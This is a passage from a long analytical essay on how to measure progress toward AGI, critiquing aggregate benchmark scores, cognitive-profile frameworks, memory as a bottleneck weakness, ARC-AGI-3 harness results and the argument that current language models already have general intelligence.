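If the pass mark were 85, the perfectly even system would pass under every rule, and the forgetful system would pass only under the ordinary average. The system with scores of 100 and 80 would pass under every rule except the minimum. So moderate unevenness barely lowers the geometric and harmonic means, but a single zero reduces both to zero.

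That is a problem if one wants to measure partial progress, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have zeros. Fourati therefore replaces any zero with a tiny positive number. With that change, these are his results:

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's score falls from 58 to 24 and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. Fourati concludes that the ordinary average overstates the models' progress.

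### How much depends on the replacement for zero

Fourati sets the tiny number, or floor, at one millionth. He says one can think of it as the smallest competence a test could detect. But the choice of floor largely determines the answer.

The formula in his main text uses scores from 0 to 100, while the appendix divides them by 100 before applying the floor. GPT-5's published geometric mean of 16 matches the appendix's method. (With the 57-point version of the scores, it would be 15.) Taken literally, the main text's formula would give about 10. He also writes that the geometric mean falls to "near zero" for both models, which is true of GPT-4 but not of GPT-5.

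One millionth is also a strange estimate of what these tests can detect. *A Definition of AGI* reports whole points, so the smallest score above zero in any domain is one out of ten. It can't tell a system with a millionth of human memory from one with a hundredth. Recalculating the scores with larger floors, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives the following:

| Measure | Floor 0.000001 | Floor 0.01 | Floor 0.1 |
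|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, geometric mean | 0.2% | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-4, area score | 7% | 12% | 24% |
| GPT-5, geometric mean | 16% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5, area score | 24% | 36% | 49% |
| Nine domains at 100 and one at 0, geometric mean | 25% | 63% | 79% |
| Nine domains at 100 and one at 0, area score | 38% | 56% | 77% |

GPT-5 stays well ahead of GPT-4 whichever floor one uses, but the size of the correction depends on the floor. With a floor of one tenth, GPT-5's area score is 49, which is not so far below the ordinary average of 58.

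The measure is also very sensitive to where the list divides memory. CHC theory, in McGrew's version, treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. *A Definition of AGI* splits them into two domains, on which GPT-5 scores 0 and 4 out of 10. If they were one domain with a score of 2 out of 10, there would be no zero to replace. GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 16 to 55, and its area score from 24 to 55, with no change in the model. The ordinary average would rise only from 58 to 62.

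Fourati tried a related experiment with an imaginary "GPT-6?", which has GPT-5's scores except that memory storage rises from 0 to 30 per cent. This raises the ordinary average by 3 points, to 61, and more than doubles the area score, to about 55. That is well above the forgetful system's area score of 38, even though the forgetful system has full marks in every other domain.

It's hard to say which of those two systems is closer to a human. Someone who wants a colleague for a long project might choose the one with some memory, even though it sees badly and reacts slowly, while someone who needs a proof checked by this evening should choose the other. A low area score is therefore a reasonable warning that a system has a severe gap, but it doesn't measure how far the system is from human level.

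The appendix also applies the geometric mean inside each domain, where the results look wrong because the rule is too strict. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 per cent to 19, or to about 5 if all the narrower abilities have equal weight, because it scores zero for adaptation. Adaptation means inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback, and is worth one point out of ten. Fourati takes this to show that the original domain scores are inflated and that even 24 per cent is an upper bound. But under the same rule, tone-deaf people would score as nearly deaf. Someone who hears and speaks perfectly but has no ear for music would lose one point out of ten for auditory processing under the original scoring. Under the weighted geometric mean, with a floor of one millionth, the same person would get 25 per cent, or 6 per cent without the weights.

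Very low scores can distort the harmonic mean even when they aren't zeros. To show that his method works with other lists, Fourati applies it to 17 benchmarks on which Google had compared its models with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. On the scores he lists, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher ordinary average than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58 to 57, but Claude leads on the geometric mean, 42 to 40, and on the harmonic mean, 17 to 11. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude 36.2 on a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, and they scored 1.0 and 1.6 on very hard competition mathematics. The 0.6-point difference in mathematics adds more to Claude's lead on the harmonic mean than the nearly 33-point difference on the screen test, because the harmonic mean depends on reciprocals, which change fastest near zero. Two models that can hardly do the mathematics shouldn't be ranked by such a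 small difference.

### The comparison with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati offers scores on two outside benchmarks as evidence for his measure. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Those scores are closer to GPT-5's area score of 24 than to its average of 58. For GPT-4 he uses BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. GPT-4 scored roughly 6 per cent on it, close to its area score of 7.

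This evidence is weak because it consists of two models and two benchmarks, one for each model, and percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. A benchmark's designers could lower every model's score by adding harder puzzles, without making any model less general. There is also no obvious reason why a puzzle score should match a score that is low mainly because the model can't remember things from a week ago. In the set of 17 benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an area score of 67 per cent but scored only 31 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

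Later models have made the comparison look worse. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2026. Nobody has published the ten domain scores needed to calculate GPT-5.5's area score, but if it still scored zero for memory storage, its area score would be at most 38 per cent, even with full marks in the other nine domains. The two scores could stay close only if its memory had also improved greatly, which progress on puzzles wouldn't show.

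*When benchmark inferences do not compose* distinguishes between using a score to describe how a system did on certain tests, to measure an ability, and to predict what the system will do elsewhere. Each use needs its own evidence. The AGI Score is a decent description of what graders found in 2025. Whether 58 or 24 better measures generality is a separate question, which a match with one puzzle benchmark can't settle.

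### Reporting a profile without a total

Another option is not to calculate a total, as Burnell and colleagues chose in Google DeepMind's cognitive framework of March 2026. They argue that earlier efforts, including the AGI Score, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. The second criticism is fair. Although a hundred points is supposed to represent a highly proficient, well-educated adult, *A Definition of AGI* doesn't report giving the whole set of tasks to a sample of such adults.

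The framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, and two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing information from the senses |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements or computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters in a scene or a task |
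| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking |
| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions in particular subjects |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding suitably |

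GPT-5's profile would look rather different under this list. It earned 29 of its points from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, none of which is a separate faculty on the list. Knowledge of the world, for example, is part of memory. Attention and metacognition have their own entries. Speed has none because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure it separately.

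The procedure has three stages. Evaluators first test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, and their solutions should be private so that developers can't train on them. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty.

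The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Besides the systems that beat the human median or reach the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues imagine a weaker one that falls below the median in at least one. They expect it to struggle in at least some real situations, while a system above the median everywhere will probably perform well in many. (The figure that illustrates the strongest profile goes beyond the 99th percentile and shows a system that beats the best person in the sample in every faculty.)

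The forgetful system has the weak kind of profile, but so does a system at the 49th percentile in attention and the 99th in everything else. Their full profiles show how different they are, which is a big advantage of a profile over a total score. Saying only that both have a weakness leaves out that difference, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to call either one AGI.

Burnell and colleagues' strict standard for the word "general" rules out the weak profile, but they never say which profile would be enough for AGI, or whether being above the median in every ability would suffice. Even for the strongest profile, they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, because no practical sample captures everything that people can do.

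A profile still needs a rule for combining results within each faculty, because each faculty covers many tasks but gets one score. Burnell and colleagues mention adding the results together or using a statistical model that accounts for each task's difficulty, but they don't choose between them.

The choice could determine whether the forgetful system's gap shows up in its score. Suppose a typical adult scores 30 out of 100 on a test of world knowledge and 60 on a test of what happened yesterday, while the forgetful system scores 100 and 0. If the memory score is the average of the two, the system gets 50 and the adult gets 45, even though the system remembers nothing from yesterday. The AGI Score at least avoids this mistake, since it keeps knowledge and memory storage in different domains.

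Measurement error also complicates any rule that requires a system to pass in every faculty. Suppose a system is slightly above the median in all ten, so that each test has a 90 per cent chance of showing it. If the errors are independent, the system will appear to be above the median in all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. Measurement error affects an average much less, because errors in different directions partly cancel out. Burnell and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty around each estimate, but they don't say how sure one has to be that a system is above the median.

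The framework is also still mostly a plan. Its three profiles are hypothetical, and large parts of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests. Burnell and colleagues say they are working with academic researchers to build these tests. They also think more research is needed on how a weakness in one faculty affects what a system can do in the real world. They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated dealings between people, but so far these predictions come from theory.

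## Which weaknesses hold back other abilities

Suppose AI systems are scored on ten domains, including memory and music. A forgetful system gets full marks in everything except memory, and a tone-deaf system gets full marks in everything except music. Any rule that treats all domains alike gives the two systems the same result, whether it takes the average or the lowest score. Yet the tone-deaf system could run a pharmacy or write a history of Portugal, while the forgetful system would struggle with either task by the second day.

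Tone-deafness is an *isolated weakness*, one whose effects stay within its own domain. Forgetfulness is a *bottleneck weakness*, one that also limits what a system can do with its other abilities. A forgetful system reasons as well on Tuesday as it did on Monday, but it has lost Monday's conclusions and has to start again. The difference is one of degree, since even tone-deafness probably makes spoken Mandarin a little harder to follow.

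Four questions help to place a weakness on this scale:

- Do other abilities depend on it? The best evidence comes from supplying the missing ability and checking whether the system gets better at other things.
- Can a tool replace it? A calculator replaces mental arithmetic almost completely, but a phrase book is a poor replacement for knowing a language.
- Can the system remedy it by learning? Someone who has never used a spreadsheet has a gap that might last a week.
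- How much ordinary work does it touch?

The answers don't always point the same way, as two kinds of human disability show.

### Blindness and amnesia

Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox when he was about a year old. In 1711 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, the post Isaac Newton had held, and he lectured on optics.

Blindness is a serious weakness when measured by how much ordinary work it affects, from driving a van to reading the label on a bottle. But reasoning, language and memory work well without sight. Blind people learn the layout of a room by touch and sound, many learn braille, and screen readers turn most digital text into speech.

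Henry Molaison, by contrast, could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953, when he was 27. To treat his severe epilepsy, the surgeon William Scoville removed part of the temporal lobe on each side of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures became less frequent. But when the psychologist Brenda Milner examined Molaison in 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. His IQ was 112, above average and slightly higher than before the operation. Scoville and Milner reported in 1957 that he would do the same jigsaw puzzles day after day and reread the same magazines without finding them familiar.

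Molaison's reasoning didn't depend on new memories, at least over the few minutes an IQ test question takes. But he couldn't do anything that required building on last week's experience. He later worked at a rehabilitation centre, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, and after months he still couldn't describe the job.

He couldn't overcome the problem by learning either, because he had mainly lost the ability to learn new facts. He could still learn some skills. In one of Milner's experiments, he practised tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he improved over three days even though each day he didn't remember having done it before. Burnell and colleagues also distinguish learning skills from learning facts in a note to their list of faculties.

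Tools help some people with amnesia a good deal. The neuropsychologist Barbara Wilson described a former law student with severe memory impairment who lived alone and earned his living by recaning chairs. He relied on an elaborate system of diaries, recorded messages and alarms, which took him years to develop.

Saunderson clearly had general intelligence. Yet he would fail the strict rule that Burnell and colleagues apply to AI systems, because perception is one of their ten faculties and he would presumably have scored below the median on it. They leave some room for such cases in a footnote, where they write that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. If so, the rule needs an exception for a weakness that leaves other abilities working well.

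Molaison is harder to classify. Most people would call him intelligent too, and his IQ supports that. But he couldn't live on his own or train for a new profession, so he wouldn't meet any definition of AGI based on the range of work a system can do. People seem to call someone generally intelligent if they reason well about whatever problem they currently face, and most definitions of AGI require more.

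Molaison had an ordinary memory for 27 years, so it is natural to describe him as an intelligent man with an injury. The same reasoning does not automatically apply to an AI system that has never retained a memory from one day to the next.

### The forgetful system's gap

The forgetful system keeps everything for a whole working day, while Molaison lost most things within minutes. But unlike him, it loses skills as well as facts. If it practised mirror drawing for three days, it would start each day as a beginner.

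If a system forgets each day's events overnight, none of its other abilities suffers within a single day. Over a longer period, its planning suffers because it forgets the plan, and its social understanding suffers because it forgets its colleagues. It can't remedy this by learning, since it forgets the remedy too. If it works out a better way to organise its notebook on Monday, it will forget the method by Tuesday unless it writes the method down.

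People with amnesia have to remember to check their notebooks, but engineers can make sure that the system reads its notebook each morning. How well the notebook replaces memory depends on the work. Appointments and decisions are easy to write down. But a programmer who finishes one part of a project usually understands the rest slightly better, and would struggle to put most of that understanding into words.

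### How a small gap spreads through jobs

Suppose only 5 per cent of tasks need overnight memory, and a job consists of 20 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance that none of them needs overnight memory is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. So about 64 per cent of jobs contain at least one task that needs it.

| Share of tasks affected | Jobs of 5 tasks with at least one | Jobs of 20 tasks | Jobs of 100 tasks |
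|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Nearly 100% |

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If 5 per cent of tasks are affected, a job of 20 tasks contains one of them on average. But the share of jobs affected could range from 5 per cent, if the affected tasks were concentrated in jobs that contained nothing else, to 100 per cent, if every job contained exactly one.

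Tasks that need overnight memory tend to cluster in certain jobs. A marriage counselor has many of them, while a proofreader has few. If half of all jobs never required overnight memory, and a tenth of the tasks in the other half did, 44 per cent of jobs would be affected instead of 64 per cent.

The system can still do most of an affected job if the 20 tasks are separate, because a human colleague can take over the affected task and leave the system with the other 19. If each task builds on the one before and nobody helps, the system gets stuck at the first affected task. It then completes only about 12 of the 20 on average, so the same weakness leaves nearly eight tasks undone instead of one.

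### Capability contortions

*A Definition of AGI* calls long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck in 2025 models, because they had to relearn the context in every interaction. The paper also compares a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. That comparison fits weaknesses that limit other abilities, but an isolated weakness is more like a broken radio, which doesn't slow the car.

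*A Definition of AGI* also argues that AI systems' bottlenecks are often hidden by "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a severe weakness in another. Its main example is the context window, the amount of text a language model can consider at once. A programmer who wants a model to know a large body of code can put all of it into the window. The model then behaves as if it had learned the code, but it is using an enormous working memory in place of long-term storage. According to the paper, this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

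Its other example is a model that gets facts wrong and looks them up in a database to compensate. The paper says this hides two separate weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no record of its own experiences that it can keep updating. The paper suggests that a real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights (the numbers set during training) to incorporate new experiences. People who mistake a workaround for the real ability may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

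A critic on an internet forum asked how to tell a contortion from a genuine ability. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which arguably uses their skill with language to make up for weak logic. GPT-5 could do this when the researchers tested it, yet they counted external memory tools as cheating. The critic added that high cost can't be the test for a contortion, because training a model is also very expensive.

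The critic's broader objection was that an AGI might consist of parts that compensate for one another. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, individual creatures called Tines are about as clever as wolves, but a pack of four or five exchanges thoughts by sound and forms a single mind as intelligent as a person. Someone could build a four-part AI system on the same principle, and an examiner who tested one part with the other three switched off would learn very little about the whole system.

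This is a good objection to switching parts off, but it doesn't show that a particular combination of parts works. The pack still has to hold a conversation, and a model with a notebook still has to remember what it learned the day before. If long contexts do break down over several weeks, a test of that length will reveal it without anyone having to decide which parts are contortions.

Burnell and colleagues give two further reasons for testing the whole system: the human brain also has interconnected modules, and testing a model on its own wouldn't show how the deployed system performs. Their framework assesses what a system can do, regardless of how. For memory, that means how much the system can remember, for how long and how accurately. A context window that empties every night does badly by those measures, however much it holds, while a notebook might do well or badly depending on what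 the system writes in it.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around the model. The test is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

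The scores therefore depend on efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. It set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the players who finished that level. A typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100 per cent, even though ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

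A language model needs a harness to play, which is the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can see of earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, with the model set to different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
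| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra's best score with it, 62.7 per cent, measures how well Astra plays when it must decide for itself what to write down. This is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

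The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own methods of managing context. It keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it becomes too long. The 99.9 per cent figure measures Astra with the memory arrangements its developer designed for it. In this harness, with reasoning set to maximum, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

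OpenAI had found out in July why these arrangements matter, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The then-official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. It could see only a record of past moves with brief notes, and it lost the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but this kind of experiment can still reveal a bottleneck, because the model and the games stayed the same and only the model's access to its own past changed.

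The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness, and that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two harnesses. That correction is important, but the headline goes too far, because GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3 per cent. That score came from the public games, which are somewhat harder than the ones behind Astra's scores, according to ARC Prize, but the difference is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap.

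A harness can also contain the solution, or much of it. The Decoder reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it doesn't want to measure the intelligence of the people who built them. This objection is weaker against OpenAI's adapter, because its features are general and OpenAI also uses them in its products. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so letting a model do the same hardly seems like an unfair advantage.

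ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should solve the games in the standard harness, and Astra falls well short of that. It called the results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim that Astra was AGI. When it launched the test, it had said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It also noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It now publishes labeled results for both harnesses.

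Astra without its usual memory therefore has a bottleneck weakness, and a general tool removes nearly all of it, at least for games this short. The human testers spent about ten minutes on each game, attempting about nine in each 90-minute session. Keeping a train of thought from one move to the next is much easier than retaining a month's experience, so the result is only limited evidence that a tool could make up for the forgetful system's weakness.

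### Long-term memory in late 2026

Weak long-term memory still held back other abilities in late 2026, although better notes had made the problem less severe. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni published on 27 October, says that language models "remain largely static" after deployment. They can use new information while it is in the context window, but they don't acquire lasting abilities from it.

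Anthropic has concentrated on the notes. In May it gave its Claude agents a feature called "dreaming", which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) describes as going over recent events and picking out memories worth storing. In November it published research on how well this works. The Hungarian news site Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes the experiments, several of which used the video game *Pokémon Red*.

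One of them compared the notes that two models kept over about 10,000 steps of the game. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, wrote nearly a million characters in 413 files and won one badge, the game's marker of progress. At one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. It recorded strategies and lessons, and left out anything it could read off the screen. Fable 5 is a stronger model in general, so we can't attribute all of its success to better notes.

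Another experiment shows how a notebook can make an AI's performance worse. Claude had to cross a cave from its western entrance to its eastern exit. It wrote down that a building beside the entrance was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. With this note in its files, it fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. The researchers then had the model review the same files offline against the verbatim log of its session. It found and corrected the mistake, then reached the city beyond the cave in just under 2,000 steps. In this one case, a single wrong memory had been holding back navigation and planning that were otherwise good enough for the task.

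The method also helped with office documents. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) describes a test in which Claude turned about 350,000 internal documents from a software company into linked reference pages over 128 sessions. Claude's score on 25 questions rose from 13 to 48 per cent. On questions that required connecting several documents about mergers and acquisitions, it scored 87 per cent with its own reference pages and 73 per cent when it searched the documents directly. Portfolio adds that maintaining such a memory takes a lot of computing power and that too much information can still overload the system. *A Definition of AGI* had described much the same problems with long contexts.

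Behrouz and Mirrokni want to put new knowledge into the model itself, using a method described in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. While the model is in use, it holds new information in parts of the network that change quickly. During a scheduled "sleep", it takes no input and transfers what it has learned to parts that change slowly. The new facts get new parameters so that they don't overwrite old facts. The model then generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different subjects, filters them, and trains on the ones that remain.

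In one test, models learned to translate into a series of languages they had never seen. Those trained by standard methods forgot the earlier languages as they learned later ones, but the model with the sleep phase forgot almost nothing. It also absorbed facts from documents better than models given ordinary further training. If results like these hold up in large commercial models, the forgetful system could overcome its weakness without a notebook. But one test of mathematical reasoning used a model with only 8 billion parameters, and Search Engine Journal still describes the method's use in Google's products as a possibility.

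None of these results shows how far the systems are from human memory. The score of 48 per cent is hard to compare with human performance because no employee has read 350,000 documents. A fairer test would be to give an AI system and some newly hired people the same month of work, let them all keep notes, and then ask them what they had learned.

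## The argument that uneven systems already qualify

A system could fail a month-long memory test and still be generally intelligent, if an argument that appeared in *Nature* in February 2026 is right. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes to the question in their title. Two of the four, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, are philosophers. Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning and Leon Bergen on linguistics. Their case comes down to five claims:

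- People have general intelligence.
- General intelligence comes in degrees and varies between people.
- It requires neither perfection nor every human ability.
- Current AI systems have enough breadth and depth of ability.
- The best explanation of how these systems behave is that they have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". This is roughly the virtual standard, but they then move to a looser one. In passages quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they say that there is no exact threshold and that we recognise general intelligence from clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which lack it even though they multiply well.

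The two standards can give different results. A system that could do only 70 per cent of human cognitive tasks would fail the definition, but it would still be much more like a person than like a calculator. The forgetful system probably meets both.

### People as the standard

Some people doubt that anyone has general intelligence. Chen and colleagues mention this view and set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one reader compares "intelligence" to "game", Wittgenstein's example of a word we use without trouble even though no definition covers every case.

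This barely weakens the argument, because its conclusion is conditional. Chen told Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for his university, that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too". If no human has general intelligence, then AI systems that lack it don't fall short of humans in that respect.

The claim that intelligence comes in degrees is true of people but harder to apply to machines. People's abilities tend to go together, so a less intelligent person is usually a bit weaker at most things. AI systems are often more uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses "savant" AI, the philosopher Susan Schneider's term for a system that is superhuman in restricted areas and far below people in others. Such a system has no obvious place on a scale that runs from a dull person to a brilliant one. The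 variation in human intelligence is a good reason not to require human-level AI to match Einstein, but it doesn't show that superb mathematics makes up for having no memory.

The claim about perfection has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues are right that a generally intelligent system can lack some human abilities, since no individual knows everything or can do every cognitive task. But it doesn't follow that the system can lack an ability nearly everyone has, such as remembering what happened yesterday. The abilities an individual lacks are mostly ones that many other people lack too, such as speaking Welsh or proving theorems.

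A better argument for that conclusion is based on people with unusual gaps in their abilities. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with neurological deficits, including Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory. He doesn't think such a deficit means a person lacks general intelligence. Most people would agree, and would say the same of Henry Molaison.

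*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an earlier Noema essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, compares language models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC already had the key property of generality because it could run any program, given enough time and storage. The analogy works for weaknesses that only make a system slower or clumsier, but not for the forgetful system's weakness, because more time doesn't help it remember.

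### Errors, bodies, goals and slow learning

Chen and colleagues reply to several objections about gaps in AI systems' abilities. They answer the objection that language models hallucinate by saying that people also have false memories and biases, and often state them with confidence.

That answers the complaint that the models make too many errors, but not the complaint that they can't tell when they are likely to be wrong. Another reader of Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. The fact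 that people also make mistakes doesn't excuse this gap in metacognition.

The gap may be closing. On OpenAI's internal tests, the hallucination rate fell from 12.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a fall from 92 to 51 per cent. The two tests evidently measure different things, and neither includes a human score.

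Chen and colleagues answer the objection that AI systems have no bodies by saying that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. They also mention Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, on Daily Nous, finds this shifty because their article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the human ability to control movement as an anthropocentric requirement. Chen and colleagues could say that motor control isn't a cognitive task, though Story thinks it is. Either way, Hawking's disability is a good example of an isolated weakness, because his physics didn't depend on his hands.

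Their answer on goals is less convincing. They concede that language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, but say that an Oracle of Delphi that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it waited for someone to ask. A commenter on Leiter Reports objects that general competence includes handling situations where nobody has specified the task, so a general system must be able to work out what is worth doing. Another commenter thinks the limitation is a product choice. Companies don't want models that develop unpredictable goals, and researchers have already studied agents that set their own goals.

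If the second commenter is right, models may have the ability without using it. But they would still have to demonstrate it, and some definitions of AGI require it. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", which the oracle is not.

The last of these objections is that children learn a concept from a few examples, whereas a language model needs vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but most jobs involve learning things that nobody could have taught in advance, such as how a particular office files its invoices. An employee who needs ten years to learn that isn't as good as one who needs a week. ARC-AGI-3 includes efficient learning in its definition of AGI, and under that definition the chess analogy fails even if Chen and colleagues are right about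 everything a model can do.

### Do the tests show enough breadth?

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson summarises:

| Tier | What it requires | Do the best language models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
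| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

Chen and colleagues don't require revolutionary breakthroughs for general intelligence, since very few people make them. In a study at the University of California San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Chen and colleagues argue that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than this.

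A short conversation with a person is good evidence of many abilities that it doesn't test, because we already know a lot about people. Someone who can hold a conversation, for example, can almost certainly remember her own address. The same inference is unsafe for an AI system, which can be very strong in one area and severely weak in another. The unevenness that Chen and colleagues want to excuse is therefore also a reason to ask for more evidence than we would from a person.

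The examples also come from different systems, whereas a human's abilities belong to one person. GPT-4.5 took the Turing test, while a commenter on Leiter Reports credits an olympiad gold to an enhanced version of Google's Gemini. This difference matters less now, since GPT-6 Astra alone scored 98 per cent on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems and can also fill in forms, build websites and write software.

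Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that no collection of benchmark scores is enough to show that a system is AGI. They say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train models on similar questions. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the Turing test because its judges were gullible. In medical tests, models kept their accuracy even when important inputs were missing, which suggests that they weren't using those inputs, and small changes to the questions disrupted their answers.

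In a 1964 psychology experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people.

Chen and colleagues don't seem to have published an answer, but their article suggests one. They agree that no single test is decisive and rely on many tests together. That works if the tests have different faults. But the critics are right that if nearly all of them pose a clear question with a checkable answer, adding another fifty reveals very little about how a system would handle a vague, month-long project.

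Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite analyses from 2023, all of which predate the systems now in dispute, that found AI could reliably do only a small part of most jobs. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but that estimate depends on costs and how quickly firms adopt AI, as well as on what AI can do. Chen and colleagues anticipate the economic argument and reply that profitability is a possible result of intelligence rather than part of it.

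The appeal to the original meaning of AGI doesn't settle much either, because Goertzel's definition stresses learning while Gubrud's is about doing jobs.

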